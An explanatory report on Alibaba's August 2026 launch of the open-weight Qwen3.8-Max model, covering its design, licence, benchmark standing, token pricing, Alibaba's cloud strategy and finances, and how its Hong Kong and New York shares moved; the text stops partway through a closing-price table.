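# How markets and AI prices reacted to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max launch

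## What Alibaba launched and how models and shares are priced

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, launched its large AI model Qwen3.8-Max on Monday 3 August 2026, and its shares rose 7% in Hong Kong that day. The 4.5% rise usually reported for New York comes from premarket trading, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). On 4 August, Bloomberg described a "death zone" that the new Chinese models had created for any competitor with neither better technology nor a lower price, in a story that Business Standard ran in India as *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* (2026).

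### The model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often parts of words. It produces each token by running everything it has read so far through a very large set of numbers, called its parameters, which it learned in training. Alibaba (2026) said in its launch notice that Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which only 95 billion are active at a time.

The gap between those two numbers comes from a design called a mixture of experts. According to the model card, the technical description that Alibaba's Qwen team published with the download, the model has 92 layers with 512 small sub-networks, or experts, to choose from. For each token, a routing step picks ten experts, and one more handles every token. About 4% of the model is therefore used for any given token, and the computing bill depends much more on that 4% than on the total size. The whole model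 still has to be held in memory, which takes 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter, far more than any single chip holds.

Qwen3.8-Max is most comparable to Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had launched on 16 July. Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The two models are therefore close in size and design.

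The version of Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba runs on its own servers has a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of 1 million tokens. That is enough for a large body of software code or many long documents. Standard attention requires a lot of computation at that length because it compares each token with every earlier one, and the work grows with the square of the length. Qwen3.8-Max uses standard attention in only one of every four layers. The other three use a variant that needs less computation because its work grows in proportion to the length.

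Alibaba built the model to work as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out long, multi-step jobs on its own. In the company's internal testing, the model worked on one software project for 16 days. Such long jobs matter for the economics because an agent that works for days uses a great many tokens.

### Release and licence

Alibaba first showed the model at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, days after Kimi K3 became available. On 3 August it opened the hosted version to developers and promised to release the weights (the trained parameters) the following week. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run under a licence. Qwen's code repository and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* both date the release of the weights to 12 August. A much smaller related model, with 27 billion parameters, followed on 14 August.

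Alibaba changed its practice when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Since the Max line began in January 2025, the company had released weights for its smaller models but not for its Max models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The change was brief. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, classes the September revision of Qwen3.8-Max as proprietary, and Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Qwen4-Max, the successor launched on 16 November, is also closed.

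The downloadable version does less than the one Alibaba hosts. It accepts only text, according to several news reports and the model card, while the hosted version also accepts images and video. Users also can't switch off the downloadable version's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this extra text adds to the cost of every reply. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the million-token context window as missing from the download, but according to Qwen, the model handles 262,144 tokens by default and users can extend that to about 1 million.

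The licence is Alibaba's own. It resembles the permissive MIT licence common in software, with two conditions for large businesses:

- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit the model.
- A company that sells access to models, or that sells an AI assistant for coding or office work, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months in a row.

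Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) interprets the second condition as protection for Alibaba's own hosting business. That seems right, because the condition applies specifically to the firms that could use Alibaba's model to undercut it. Forkast also links the jump in the shares to the licence, but the shares moved nine days before the weights came out. Qwen's later licence for a related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is stricter, requiring a separate agreement from any company in those two lines of business, whatever its revenue, unless it uses the model only internally.

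### Where the model ranked

The independent evidence from August puts Qwen3.8-Max just below the world's best models. Some of it comes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Qwen3.8-Max entered the text ranking in fifth place. Oman Observer's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026) lists the models ahead of it as Claude Fable 5 and three versions of Claude Opus, all from the American company Anthropic. In the ranking for images, Qwen3.8-Max came second with 1,301 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,315. Arena's points work like chess ratings, and under the usual formula a 14-point lead means the stronger model wins about 52 votes in 100. The image result applies only to the hosted version, because the downloadable one cannot take images.

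Artificial Analysis combines results from its own tests in an Intelligence Index, but reports of Qwen3.8-Max's August score differ. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives it 56 points, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives it 58, fifth overall and second among open-weight models. The second report also lists higher scores for Kimi K3 (60 rather than 57) and the older Qwen3.7-Max (47 rather than 46), so the scoring probably changed. Either way, Qwen3.8-Max was about level with Claude Opus 4.8, a little below Kimi K3, and ten or eleven points above Qwen3.7-Max.

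Qwen3.8-Max did better still on agent tasks. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models on tasks from real occupations, it scored 1,739, behind only Claude Opus 5 and, by four points, Claude Fable 5. It scored 51.3% on a test of simulated banking requests, the best result of any model. It was weaker on factual reliability. The Decoder reports that it answered about 31% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, much like Qwen3.7-Max, but that its hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40% because it guessed far more often where Qwen3.7-Max would have declined to answer.

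Alibaba itself made a stronger claim, that Qwen3.8-Max's scores were comparable to those of Claude Fable 5 and sometimes better. Some are better, but whether the scores are comparable depends on the subject. Qwen's model card lists scores for both models on 26 benchmarks. Fable 5 leads on 17, Qwen3.8-Max leads on seven, and they tie on two. These counts ignore the size of each lead, but the scores are not comparable in coding, where Fable 5 leads by 80.0 to 67.7 on SWE-bench Pro and by 88.8 to 73.5 on FrontierSWE. Qwen3.8-Max has its clearest lead in following instructions, 82.8 to 63.5 on IFBench, and it also leads on one test of legal work and one of financial work.

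Forkast calls these numbers marketing material because Alibaba tested its model and the rivals' models in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and time limits). The table's footnotes partly support this. On Terminal Bench, one of the seven wins, Alibaba ran its own model in one harness and used the rivals' best published scores, which came from other harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, however, it re-ran every model on the same corrected set of tasks and lost, which suggests that it didn't rig the comparison.

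As of December 2026, the frontier (the best capability available) is well beyond all of these models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one scale, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September revision 34 points on a rebuilt index, against a median of 44 for comparable models. The rebuilt index uses different tests, so the 34 does not mean that the model got worse after August.

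### How a model earns money

Companies that host models bill by the token. The list price is the published charge per million tokens, usually with a lower rate for input (what the model reads) and a higher rate for output (what it writes, including its reasoning). Many hosts discount cached input, which is text the model has already processed in the same conversation. Alibaba charges an eighth of the normal input price for cached input.

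A buyer cares more about the cost per task, which is what the model costs to complete one test task. Leaving the cache aside, the sum is simple:

cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Two models with the same list price can differ many times over in cost per task. Agents widen the difference because they work in steps, and the host usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If every step adds one unit of text, the host sends one unit at the first step, two at the second, and n(n + 1)/2 in total over n steps. A job of 14 steps therefore takes 105 units and a job of 64 steps takes 2,080, about twenty times as much.

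These step counts are from GDPval-AA, where The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, up from 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. Its input grew fifteenfold, close to what the simple calculation gives. Alibaba cut its list price with the new model, but the average cost of a task on the Intelligence Index more than doubled. Comparing only list prices therefore makes a model like this one look cheaper than it is to use.

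Some customers pay a fixed subscription fee for an application that includes the model, instead of paying per token. Alibaba's application is QwenWork, an assistant for office work, which in August was free in China as a public test and available by subscription in the United States. With a subscription, the seller bears the risk that a user uses more tokens than the fee covers.

Because the model's weights are open, anyone with the machines to run it can do so without paying Alibaba per token. Alibaba's earlier open models were also free on a customer's own hardware and cost money only through Alibaba Cloud, according to Open Source For You. Alibaba gives away less this way with a 2.4-trillion-parameter model than with a small one, because few organisations can run a model that large and the rest must rent it from a provider. The free download therefore works partly as advertising for the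 cloud business. Alibaba Cloud reports that before the launch the chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected annual recurring revenue from model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter.

Companies other than Alibaba can also host the model, and Artificial Analysis counts four that offer the downloadable version as a paid service. Competition among hosts tends to push the price down towards the cost of computing, which is good for developers but makes it harder for the company that trained the model to recover its spending. This is the reason for the $50 million clause, which lets small hosts spread the model but makes large ones negotiate with Alibaba. Moonshot had already done something similar with Kimi K3. According to Open Source For You, it asks commercial hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue for a share of up to 30%.

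### One company, two share prices

Alibaba's ordinary shares trade in Hong Kong in Hong Kong dollars, and its American depositary shares (ADSs) trade in New York in US dollars. A bank issues the ADSs against ordinary shares it holds in custody. Each ADS represents eight ordinary shares.

Holders can exchange ordinary shares for ADSs, or the reverse, for a fee, which ties the two prices together. If an ADS costs noticeably more than eight ordinary shares, traders buy shares in Hong Kong, convert them, and sell the ADSs in New York until the gap closes. Hong Kong keeps its currency between 7.75 and 7.85 to the US dollar, so exchange-rate changes have very little effect on the comparison. At 7.8 to the dollar, an ordinary share at HK$100 corresponds to an ADS at 8 × 100 ÷ 7.8, or about $102.60. The eight-to-one ratio affects only the price level, so a 1% rise in the company's value raises both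 prices by 1%.

The two percentages for a given day can still differ because the exchanges are never open at the same time. Hong Kong trades from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., with an hour's break at noon. New York's main session also runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. local time, which is 12 hours behind Hong Kong in summer and 13 in winter. In August, that session starts at 9:30 p.m. Hong Kong time and ends at 4 the next morning. New York's premarket trading, which has lower volume and less reliable prices, can start at 4 a.m. local time, which in August is when Hong Kong closes.

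News that breaks during the Hong Kong day, as the launch did, moves the ordinary shares first, and the ADS follows. Monday's move in Hong Kong is also measured from the Friday close there, while the New York move is measured from a close 12 hours later, by which time the ADS may already have moved on other news. The 7% and the 4.5% largely reflect the same change in value, so adding them would count it twice.

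## Eddie Wu's AI and cloud strategy before the launch

Qwen3.8-Max came out of a spending plan Eddie Wu had announced 17 months earlier. On 24 February 2025, Alibaba committed at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years to cloud computing and AI infrastructure, more than it had spent on the two in the previous decade, according to Alibaba (2025). Wu named artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual and physical work people do, as the company's main long-term aim. He saw the cloud as Alibaba's clearest source of revenue from AI because he expected AI to generate a growing share of the world's data, which cloud networks would have to process and deliver, and Alibaba ran the largest public cloud in China.

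At the time, the cloud business was growing slowly, with revenue from outside customers up 11% in a year. Caixin (2025) warned that the spending would cut short-term profits in a business that already struggled to match its American rivals' profitability.

### The September 2025 speech

Wu set out the fuller argument on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) gives the speech in English. Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system, the layer between a computer's hardware and its programs, as Windows and Android are now. People would say what they want in ordinary language, and the model would write or call the software needed. He also predicted that a "super AI cloud" would become the next computer, because running such models for everyone would take data centres with millions of chips. He expected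 only five or six such clouds in the world.

Wu used the operating-system prediction to justify giving models away. He said Qwen was open so that it could become the "Android" of the AI era, because open models would reach far more uses than closed ones. He used the cloud prediction to explain how Alibaba would make money. He called tokens "the electricity of the future" and said Alibaba would supply them through its cloud, much as the owner of power stations supplies electricity.

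Wu promised to continue the 380-billion-yuan plan "with more to follow", but named no new total. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy by 2032 as in 2022. Investors liked the speech, and Alibaba's Hong Kong shares closed 9.2% higher that day (Chen, *Alibaba's Stock in Hong Kong Hits Four-Year High*).

The commitment to openness did not extend to the Max models, and on the day of the speech Alibaba unveiled a closed one, Qwen3-Max. Eight months later, Wu and the chairman, Joe Tsai, wrote about chips, cloud, models and applications in their letter to shareholders in Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026). They did not mention open models and gave no indication that the company would release the weights of a Max model in August.

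### Reorganising the AI teams

Alibaba's AI organisation was in some trouble by early 2026. Hall's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) reports that Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen models, resigned in early March, the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that teams held separate pools of computing capacity, and that only about half of the company's total capacity was in use over the Lunar New Year holiday.

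On 16 March Wu put five units into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub, and took charge of it himself. The units were Tongyi Laboratory, which develops the models; the business that sells access to them; the Qwen unit; Wukong, an AI agent platform for companies; and the AI Innovation unit. The annual report gives the group's mission as "creating, delivering, and applying tokens", which fits the electricity comparison from September.

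On 8 April Wu turned Tongyi Laboratory into a full business unit and set up a technology committee under his leadership, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reports. In June the company merged Tongyi with another team, Future Life Lab. Both teams had been developing video generators, and DigiTimes suggests the merger could reduce this overlap.

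Releases sped up after March. Qwen3.6-Plus, released on 2 April, soon processed a record 1.4 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. The staffing problem was harder to fix. Caixin puts the large-model team at ByteDance, TikTok's owner and Alibaba's main Chinese rival in AI, at 1,500 people, against about 600 at Tongyi and about 100 on Qwen.

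### The revenue targets

On 19 March 2026, the same day Alibaba reported a 67% fall in quarterly profit, Wu set a target for its cloud and AI businesses to reach more than $100 billion in annual revenue from outside customers within five years. Morningstar's *Alibaba Earnings* equates this to 690 billion yuan and growth of over 40% a year, with a profit margin that should eventually reach 20%. Caixin puts the required growth at 45% a year and says Alibaba would need about 40% of China's business AI market, which JPMorgan expects to reach $243 billion by 2030. Alibaba held 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, so it mostly has to keep its share while the market grows rapidly.

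The May targets were nearer and easier to check. On the 13 May earnings call, Wu said that annualised recurring revenue from models and applications would pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). Annualised recurring revenue scales the current rate of repeat business up to a full year, so 10 billion yuan means about 830 million a month. The first target looked safe because management said on the call that the figure was already above 8 billion. Reaching the second from 10 billion at the end of June would require growth of about 20% every month until the end of December.

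Wu also expected AI products to rise from 30% of the cloud's external revenue to more than 50% in about a year. If external revenue grew 40% over that year, from 100 to 140, AI revenue would have to more than double, from 30 to 70, to reach half of the total. AI would then supply all of the growth, with other revenue staying at 70. If the total grew faster than 40%, as Wu also expected, AI revenue would have to grow even more to reach half.

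Models and applications were still a small part of the AI business. Their 8 billion yuan was less than a quarter of the 35.8 billion a year that AI products were bringing in, even if all 8 billion counted as cloud revenue. Much of the rest presumably came from renting computing power to companies that train or run their own models.

### From free weights to cloud revenue

One of Alibaba's reasons for giving away model weights is to attract developers. A good free model gets them to build on it without a sales force, and what they build gives them a reason to stay. By September 2025 Alibaba had released more than 300 open models, and developers had made over 170,000 variants of them. Total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, passed 1 billion in January 2026, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). But Alibaba earns nothing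 from a download itself, and one company's automated systems can download the same file many times. Developers also leave when a better model appears. Caixin reports that when demand for agents took off in early 2026, Qwen3.5 was behind start-ups' models in programming, the skill that agents depend on most.

Developers then have to use the model heavily. Agents increase usage because a long job takes many more tokens than a conversation. Alibaba's management told analysts on a call in May that better coding ability had driven most of the recent growth in demand, and that Model Studio, the platform where Alibaba sells access to models, would grow more than tenfold between late 2025 and the middle of 2026. Futu's *阿里巴巴2026財年Q4業績直播(即時傳譯)*, a transcript of the call in Chinese and English, also records Jialong Shi of the bank Nomura expressing doubt because Chinese companies have long been unwilling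 to pay for software subscriptions. Management replied that a company will keep buying tokens as long as the work they do is worth more than they cost. That is a good reason to expect demand for tokens, but it applies equally to those from any other seller.

The weakest step is getting people who use Qwen to use it on Alibaba's cloud. Other hosts can offer the same weights without having to recover the cost of training them. Wu's comparison with Android fails here. Phone makers can use Android's basic code for free, but they need an agreement with Google to get its app store and its own apps. Qwen's weights work without anything more from Alibaba, except where the licence requires it. The $50 million clause in the Qwen3.8-Max licence is an attempt to give Alibaba by contract the leverage that Google has through its apps.

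Alibaba itself profits from the same weakness in other companies' models. Model Studio hosts open and closed models from outside developers, and management described China's AI start-ups as partners rather than competitors in this business. When Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the new recurring revenue came from Alibaba's own models, management said the great majority did, including revenue from its voice and video models. This doesn't show that open weights bring in customers, because management did not separate open models from closed ones. The Max models available on the platform at the time were closed, so no rival could have hosted them.

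Alibaba has three plausible advantages over other hosts of the same model. It can offer text, voice, image and video models together, which management expects customers to need. It can keep some features for its hosted version, as it did with image input in Qwen3.8-Max. And it may be able to run the model more cheaply, since it designs the model, the data centre and some of the chips.

A shortage of computing power also protects Alibaba for now. Management said in May that customers were queuing for capacity and accepting higher token prices. A rival host takes little business from Alibaba by serving customers Alibaba had no room for. Rival hosts become a greater danger once supply catches up, which management expected to take at least three to five years. Alibaba's pricing power was very new. Two months before management's comments, Hall had reported that competition among Chinese companies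 had pushed token prices down dramatically and raised questions about whether anyone could make a profit.

Selling tokens is more attractive to Alibaba than selling raw computing. A cloud company can rent out a server by the hour, or run a model on it and charge for the output. Management said the same server brings in more revenue and gross profit when Model Studio uses it. Software improvements also let each chip produce more tokens, which lowers the cost per token without new equipment.

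Alibaba also has its own chip-design company, T-Head, which had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, with external customers using over 60% of them, according to Caixin (2026). On the May call, management argued that making its own chips spares Alibaba the markup that suppliers charge. The leading foreign suppliers of AI chips keep 60% to 80% of the price as gross profit, so a chip that sells for 100 costs them between 20 and 40 to produce. By this arithmetic, T-Head could spend two and a half to five times as much as a foreign supplier to produce the same amount of computing power before buying became cheaper for Alibaba. This leaves out the cost of designing the chips and the extra electricity that less efficient ones use.

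Management acknowledged that T-Head's chips made up only a small part of Alibaba Cloud's computing capacity, that Chinese factories could not make enough of them, and that Chinese manufacturing was behind the best foreign processes in energy use and efficiency. Alibaba still had to buy hardware in a tight market, where installing the same server cost more than twice as much as two years before. Wu claimed that Alibaba was the only AI cloud provider in China able to deliver its own AI chips at scale, but this is hard to accept because Huawei also runs a cloud on AI chips it designs.

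Alibaba calls its combination of chips, cloud, models and applications "full-stack AI". The best argument for it is that profits in AI may move unpredictably between layers. If competition among hosts pushes token prices down to the cost of production, the host with the cheapest chips still makes money. If models become interchangeable, Alibaba can earn money from applications or from renting out servers. According to the annual report, the layers also improve one another, because applications produce data on real tasks, which the company can use to train better models. The drawback is that Alibaba has to pay for every layer at once, while customers can still pick the best supplier for each.

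### Who was paying

Alibaba's business was uneven in the March quarter, the last for which investors had full results before the launch. The figures below, in billions of yuan, come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Profit is adjusted EBITA, the company's preferred measure of operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and write-downs of intangible assets.

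| | March quarter 2026 | March quarter 2025 | Year to March 2026 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 41.6 | 30.1 | 158.1 | 118.0 |
| Cloud profit | 3.8 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| Chinese e-commerce profit | 24.0 | 39.7 | 107.5 | 193.2 |
| "All others" profit | −21.2 | −3.4 | −35.7 | −9.5 |
| Group profit | 5.1 | 32.6 | 76.4 | 173.1 |
| Cash from operations | 9.4 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 163.5 |
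| Free cash flow | −17.3 | 3.7 | −46.6 | 73.9 |

Cloud revenue grew 38% from a year earlier but was slightly below the December quarter's 43.3 billion yuan. External revenue, which comes from outside customers, grew 40%. AI products brought in 9.0 billion yuan, which was 30% of external revenue, not of the total. This implies external revenue of about 30 billion yuan, with the remaining 12 billion or so of cloud revenue coming from Alibaba's own businesses.

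The cloud division's 9.1% profit margin makes AI look more profitable than it was, because the division sells access to models without carrying the full cost of developing them. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, said on the call that spending on foundation models and the Qwen app was a main reason for the loss in "All others", a separate segment. That quarterly loss was more than five times the cloud division's profit, although the segment also includes supermarkets, logistics and maps.

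Alibaba paid for all this mainly from its Chinese shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall. Their profits were under pressure because the company was also spending heavily on quick commerce, the delivery of meals and groceries within about half an hour. Quick-commerce revenue rose 57% in the quarter, but profit in the Chinese e-commerce group fell 40%. Xu said that profit would have been stable without the quick-commerce losses. Revenue from merchants' advertising and commissions grew only 1%, or 8% excluding an accounting change.

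Capital expenditure was 26.9 billion yuan in the quarter and 126.1 billion in the year. The group-wide total for the plan's first full year was almost exactly a third of the original 380 billion yuan, which put Alibaba's spending on pace. Caixin estimates that ByteDance spent more in 2025, nearly 150 billion yuan against Alibaba's 124 billion.

Xu told analysts that AI investment was the main reason for the negative free cash flow, but the full-year accounts point more towards quick commerce, which includes meal delivery. Free cash flow fell by 120 billion yuan, and 87 billion of that came from lower cash from operations, before any spending on data centres. Some of the 87 billion went on AI, including advertising for the Qwen app, but the e-commerce group's profit alone fell by 86 billion.

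Alibaba held 521 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of March, and about $38 billion after subtracting its debts, so it was in no danger of running out of money.

### Doubts about the return

Investors had become sceptical well before the May results. Caixin reports JPMorgan's view that the market was valuing Alibaba on its domestic e-commerce profits alone and giving almost no value to cloud and AI. If so, good news about AI could move the shares a lot, because little of it was already in the price. Morningstar was more positive. It rated the shares as very cheap and estimated their fair value at $258 per ADS, even though profits had missed its forecast.

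On the May call, Kenneth Fong of UBS asked how investors should judge the return on AI spending that had lifted cloud growth to 40% but was dragging down cash flow and profit. Wu compared AI to manufacturing, where a company that wants to sell more must first build a factory. He said Alibaba needed two, one for training models and one for running them, and that their size would limit its future revenue. He also said that almost no AI chip in Alibaba's servers was idle, and that the return on data centres over the next three to five years was very certain. Wu has also said that capital expenditure has to come first and should pay for itself within three years, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

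The factory comparison is a fair reply to anyone who expects revenue before the machines needed to produce it are in place. Full servers are weaker evidence than Wu suggested. They show that demand exceeds supply at today's prices, but a company can still earn too little on full servers, and Alibaba was using some of its own for training and for its free app.

For Wu's three-year payback to hold, the 126 billion yuan that Alibaba spent in the year to March 2026 would have to bring in about 42 billion a year after running costs. The cloud division's profit that year was 14.3 billion after depreciation. Before depreciation it was at most 51 billion, even if the entire group's depreciation of about 37 billion is counted as the division's, and that came from all the equipment the division had ever bought. Much of the new equipment had been running for only a few months, so these figures don't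 prove Wu wrong, but they do mean that the new data centres have to earn much more on each yuan than the old ones did to pay for themselves in three years.

Gary Yu of Morgan Stanley asked how much capital expenditure the targets would need. Management replied that Alibaba needed about ten times the data-centre capacity it had in 2022, and that the cost would far exceed the 380 billion yuan in its original plan. Part of that increase comes from the longer period, because the original plan covers three years and the answer referred to a five-year goal. Five years at the existing pace would already cost about 630 billion. Management also said it would lease some of the capacity and build some with partners, which would spread the cost and keep part of it out of capital expenditure.

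Management said cloud profit margins came second to growth and market share, though it expected margins to improve. Shareholders would therefore have to wait for the profits. The first of Wu's forecasts that could be checked was the 10-billion-yuan target for the June quarter, but Alibaba had not yet published that quarter's results when it launched Qwen3.8-Max.

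## How Alibaba's shares moved, from the July preview to 3 August

Alibaba's shares were already rising quickly when it launched Qwen3.8-Max. The ADS rose by roughly a third in New York, from about $96 at the end of June to about $127 at the close on 3 August. One of the biggest jumps in those five weeks came on 8 July, twelve days before the preview. The ADS was trading 10.6% higher that day, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026). Technology shares in Hong Kong were also rising strongly.

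### Kimi K3 and the July preview

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July sent shares in Z.ai, another Beijing start-up, down 40% in two days. Z.ai's own model, GLM-5.2, had attracted a lot of attention since June, and Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that the company's newly listed shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July. At times Z.ai was worth more than HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion), about 1,200 times its revenue of $106 million the year before. A valuation that high depends on the company staying ahead for years, but Kimi K3 arrived only about a month after GLM-5.2.

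Chip shares fell too. Many investors had assumed that American companies could keep their lead in AI by outspending Chinese rivals on computing power, and Kimi K3 made this less certain. Gordon reports that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, fell 1.6% and that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

Kimi K3 probably doesn't explain all of the selling, because investors who had borrowed to buy chip shares were also cutting their debts. In early August, Morgan Stanley estimated that hedge funds in South Korea, where chipmakers dominate the market, were about three-quarters of the way through this process, according to *港股强势收高站稳26000点 阿里大模型引爆股价涨超7%* (曾, 2026), a market report in China's National Business Daily.

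Alibaba was in a better position than Z.ai because it could gain from Moonshot's success, even if a strong rival model hurt Qwen. It owns part of Moonshot and rents computing power to other AI companies.

Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max on Monday 20 July. Its shares rose as much as 5.6% that day, to HK$118.9, and stood at HK$118.4 at 1:10 p.m., up 5.2%, according to *異動股丨阿里升半成 推旗艦模型Qwen3.8 Max預覽版* in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報). The Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main share index, was also up 510 points at midday, or about 2%, after losing 446 points the previous Friday. Alibaba's market-adjusted return, its percentage move minus the index's, was therefore about 3 percentage points.

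Also in July, Chinese regulators approved Apple's AI service, Apple Intelligence, for use in China, with Qwen as one of the models behind it. 台灣產經新聞網's *阿里巴巴股價因發布Qwen3.8 Max AI模型而大漲* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 24 July, describes this as a direct route to Apple's large Chinese customer base. It also says that Alibaba offered early use of the preview at about a tenth of the normal price. The discount would attract users but bring in little revenue, so the Apple approval was probably the better news for shareholders.

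By the end of July, Alibaba had lost its lead over the market. Its Hong Kong shares closed at HK$117.0 on Friday 31 July, 4% above their level of about HK$112.5 before the preview. The Hang Seng rose by between 3.5% and 5.7% over the same two weeks, a wide range because the 信報 headlines place its 17 July close only between about 24,490 and 25,000. When the launch came, Alibaba's shares had done about as well as the market since the preview, or slightly worse.

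### The closing prices on 3 August

Alibaba closed at HK$125.2 in Hong Kong on Monday 3 August, its highest price in nearly two months. The shares rose HK$8.2, or 7.01%, from Friday's close of HK$117.0 (黄, 2026, *恒指、恒科飘红，科网股走强，阿里巴巴大涨7%，百度涨近3.8%*).

Reports of Alibaba's rise in New York differ because they use figures from different times of the day. Ten minutes into premarket trading, the ADS was up 4.3% (每日经济新闻, *阿里巴巴在美上市的股票在盘前交易中上涨4.3%*, 2026). The widely repeated 4.5% is also a premarket figure. The ADS was up a little over 3% when the main session opened (第一财经, *美股开盘丨三大指数集体高开 阿里巴巴涨逾3%*, 2026) and closed up 4.13% (樊, *美股8月开门红道指新高！半导体指数低开高走闪迪大涨超6%，亚马逊市值破3万亿，原油大跌*, 2026). The closing figure, which puts the ADS at about $127.30, is the right one to compare with Hong Kong's 7.01%.

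The rise of HK$8.2 per share added about HK$157 billion, or $20 billion, to Alibaba's market value. Equibles' *BABA · Alibaba Group Holding Ltd* lists 2.40 billion shares counted as ADSs, and the unrounded figure converts to about 19.17 billion ordinary shares.

The HK$157 billion is the rise in Alibaba's market value, not the amount investors put into the company. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by all of a company's shares, including the great majority that nobody traded, so a modest amount of buying can add a very large sum. Mainland Chinese investors, who were buying heavily that day, made net purchases of just over HK$11 billion across the whole Hong Kong market.

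Still, it is hard to believe that the launch alone was worth the full $20 billion. The Bamboo Works' *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd (BABA.US)* shows the shares trading at 17.7 times annual earnings on 31 July. At that multiple, $20 billion of extra value requires about $1.1 billion of extra profit a year. If Alibaba earned the 20% margin it eventually hopes for in cloud and AI, it would need about $5.7 billion (40 billion yuan) of extra annual revenue. That is more than the 30 billion yuan Wu was targeting for annualised revenue from all models and applications at the end of 2026. Investors pay a higher multiple for profits they expect to grow quickly, which would reduce the revenue needed.

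### Comparing the rise with the market

On 3 August the Hang Seng rose 0.48% and the Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers the largest technology companies listed in Hong Kong, rose 0.96%. Alibaba's shares therefore outperformed the Hang Seng by 6.5 percentage points and the Tech Index by 6.1.

Both figures are slightly too low, because Alibaba is a member of both indices and its own rise pulled them up. If *w* is Alibaba's weight in an index, then:

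index return = *w* × Alibaba's return + (1 − *w*) × return of the other members

If Alibaba made up 6.9% of the Hang Seng, its rise would account for the index's entire gain. The index's rules cap each member at 8% when the weights are reset, and Alibaba is large enough to be near the cap. At a weight of 8%, Alibaba would have added 0.56 percentage points to the index, which rose 0.48%, so the other members would have fallen by about 0.1% on average. Alibaba would then have outperformed them by 7.1 percentage points. With the same 8% weight in the technology index, Alibaba would have accounted for more than half of that index's gain and outperformed the other members by 6.6 percentage points.

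The choice of comparison matters much more than this correction. RTHK's *Alibaba opens door for HK stocks rise with next-gen AI* (2026) reports a fall of 5.1% in the Star50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai. Alibaba beat it by 12 points, but that gap is more informative about the Star50 than about Alibaba, because chip stocks, which make up much of the index, were falling sharply across Asia that day.

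Alibaba's lead was much smaller against the most similar companies, Tencent and Baidu, which are also big internet companies that develop AI models and sell cloud computing. Tencent, which owns China's largest messaging app, rose 3.20%, and Baidu, which runs the country's largest search engine, rose 3.78%. Alibaba beat their average by 3.5 percentage points, so these peers shared about half of its rise.

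This comparison isn't perfect either. Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model had just reached third place in OpenRouter's weekly usage ranking after growing more than tenfold in a week, which could have affected Tencent's shares. Alibaba's launch could also have raised the peers' shares by making investors more optimistic about Chinese AI, or lowered them because Qwen competes with their models. If it raised them, subtracting the peers' gains would remove part of the launch's effect.

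### Why New York rose less

Alibaba's ADS rose 5.1% in New York on Friday 31 July, from $116.32 to $122.25, in a session that began after Hong Kong had closed for the weekend. Part of the 7% rise in Hong Kong on Monday was therefore the shares catching up with New York.

The table gives every close in dollars per ADS to show how much each session added. It uses eight ordinary shares per ADS and 7.84 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, the rate implied by Gordon's conversion of Z.ai's market value.

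| Close | Price | Dollars per ADS | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Thursday 30 July | $116.32 | 116.3 | |
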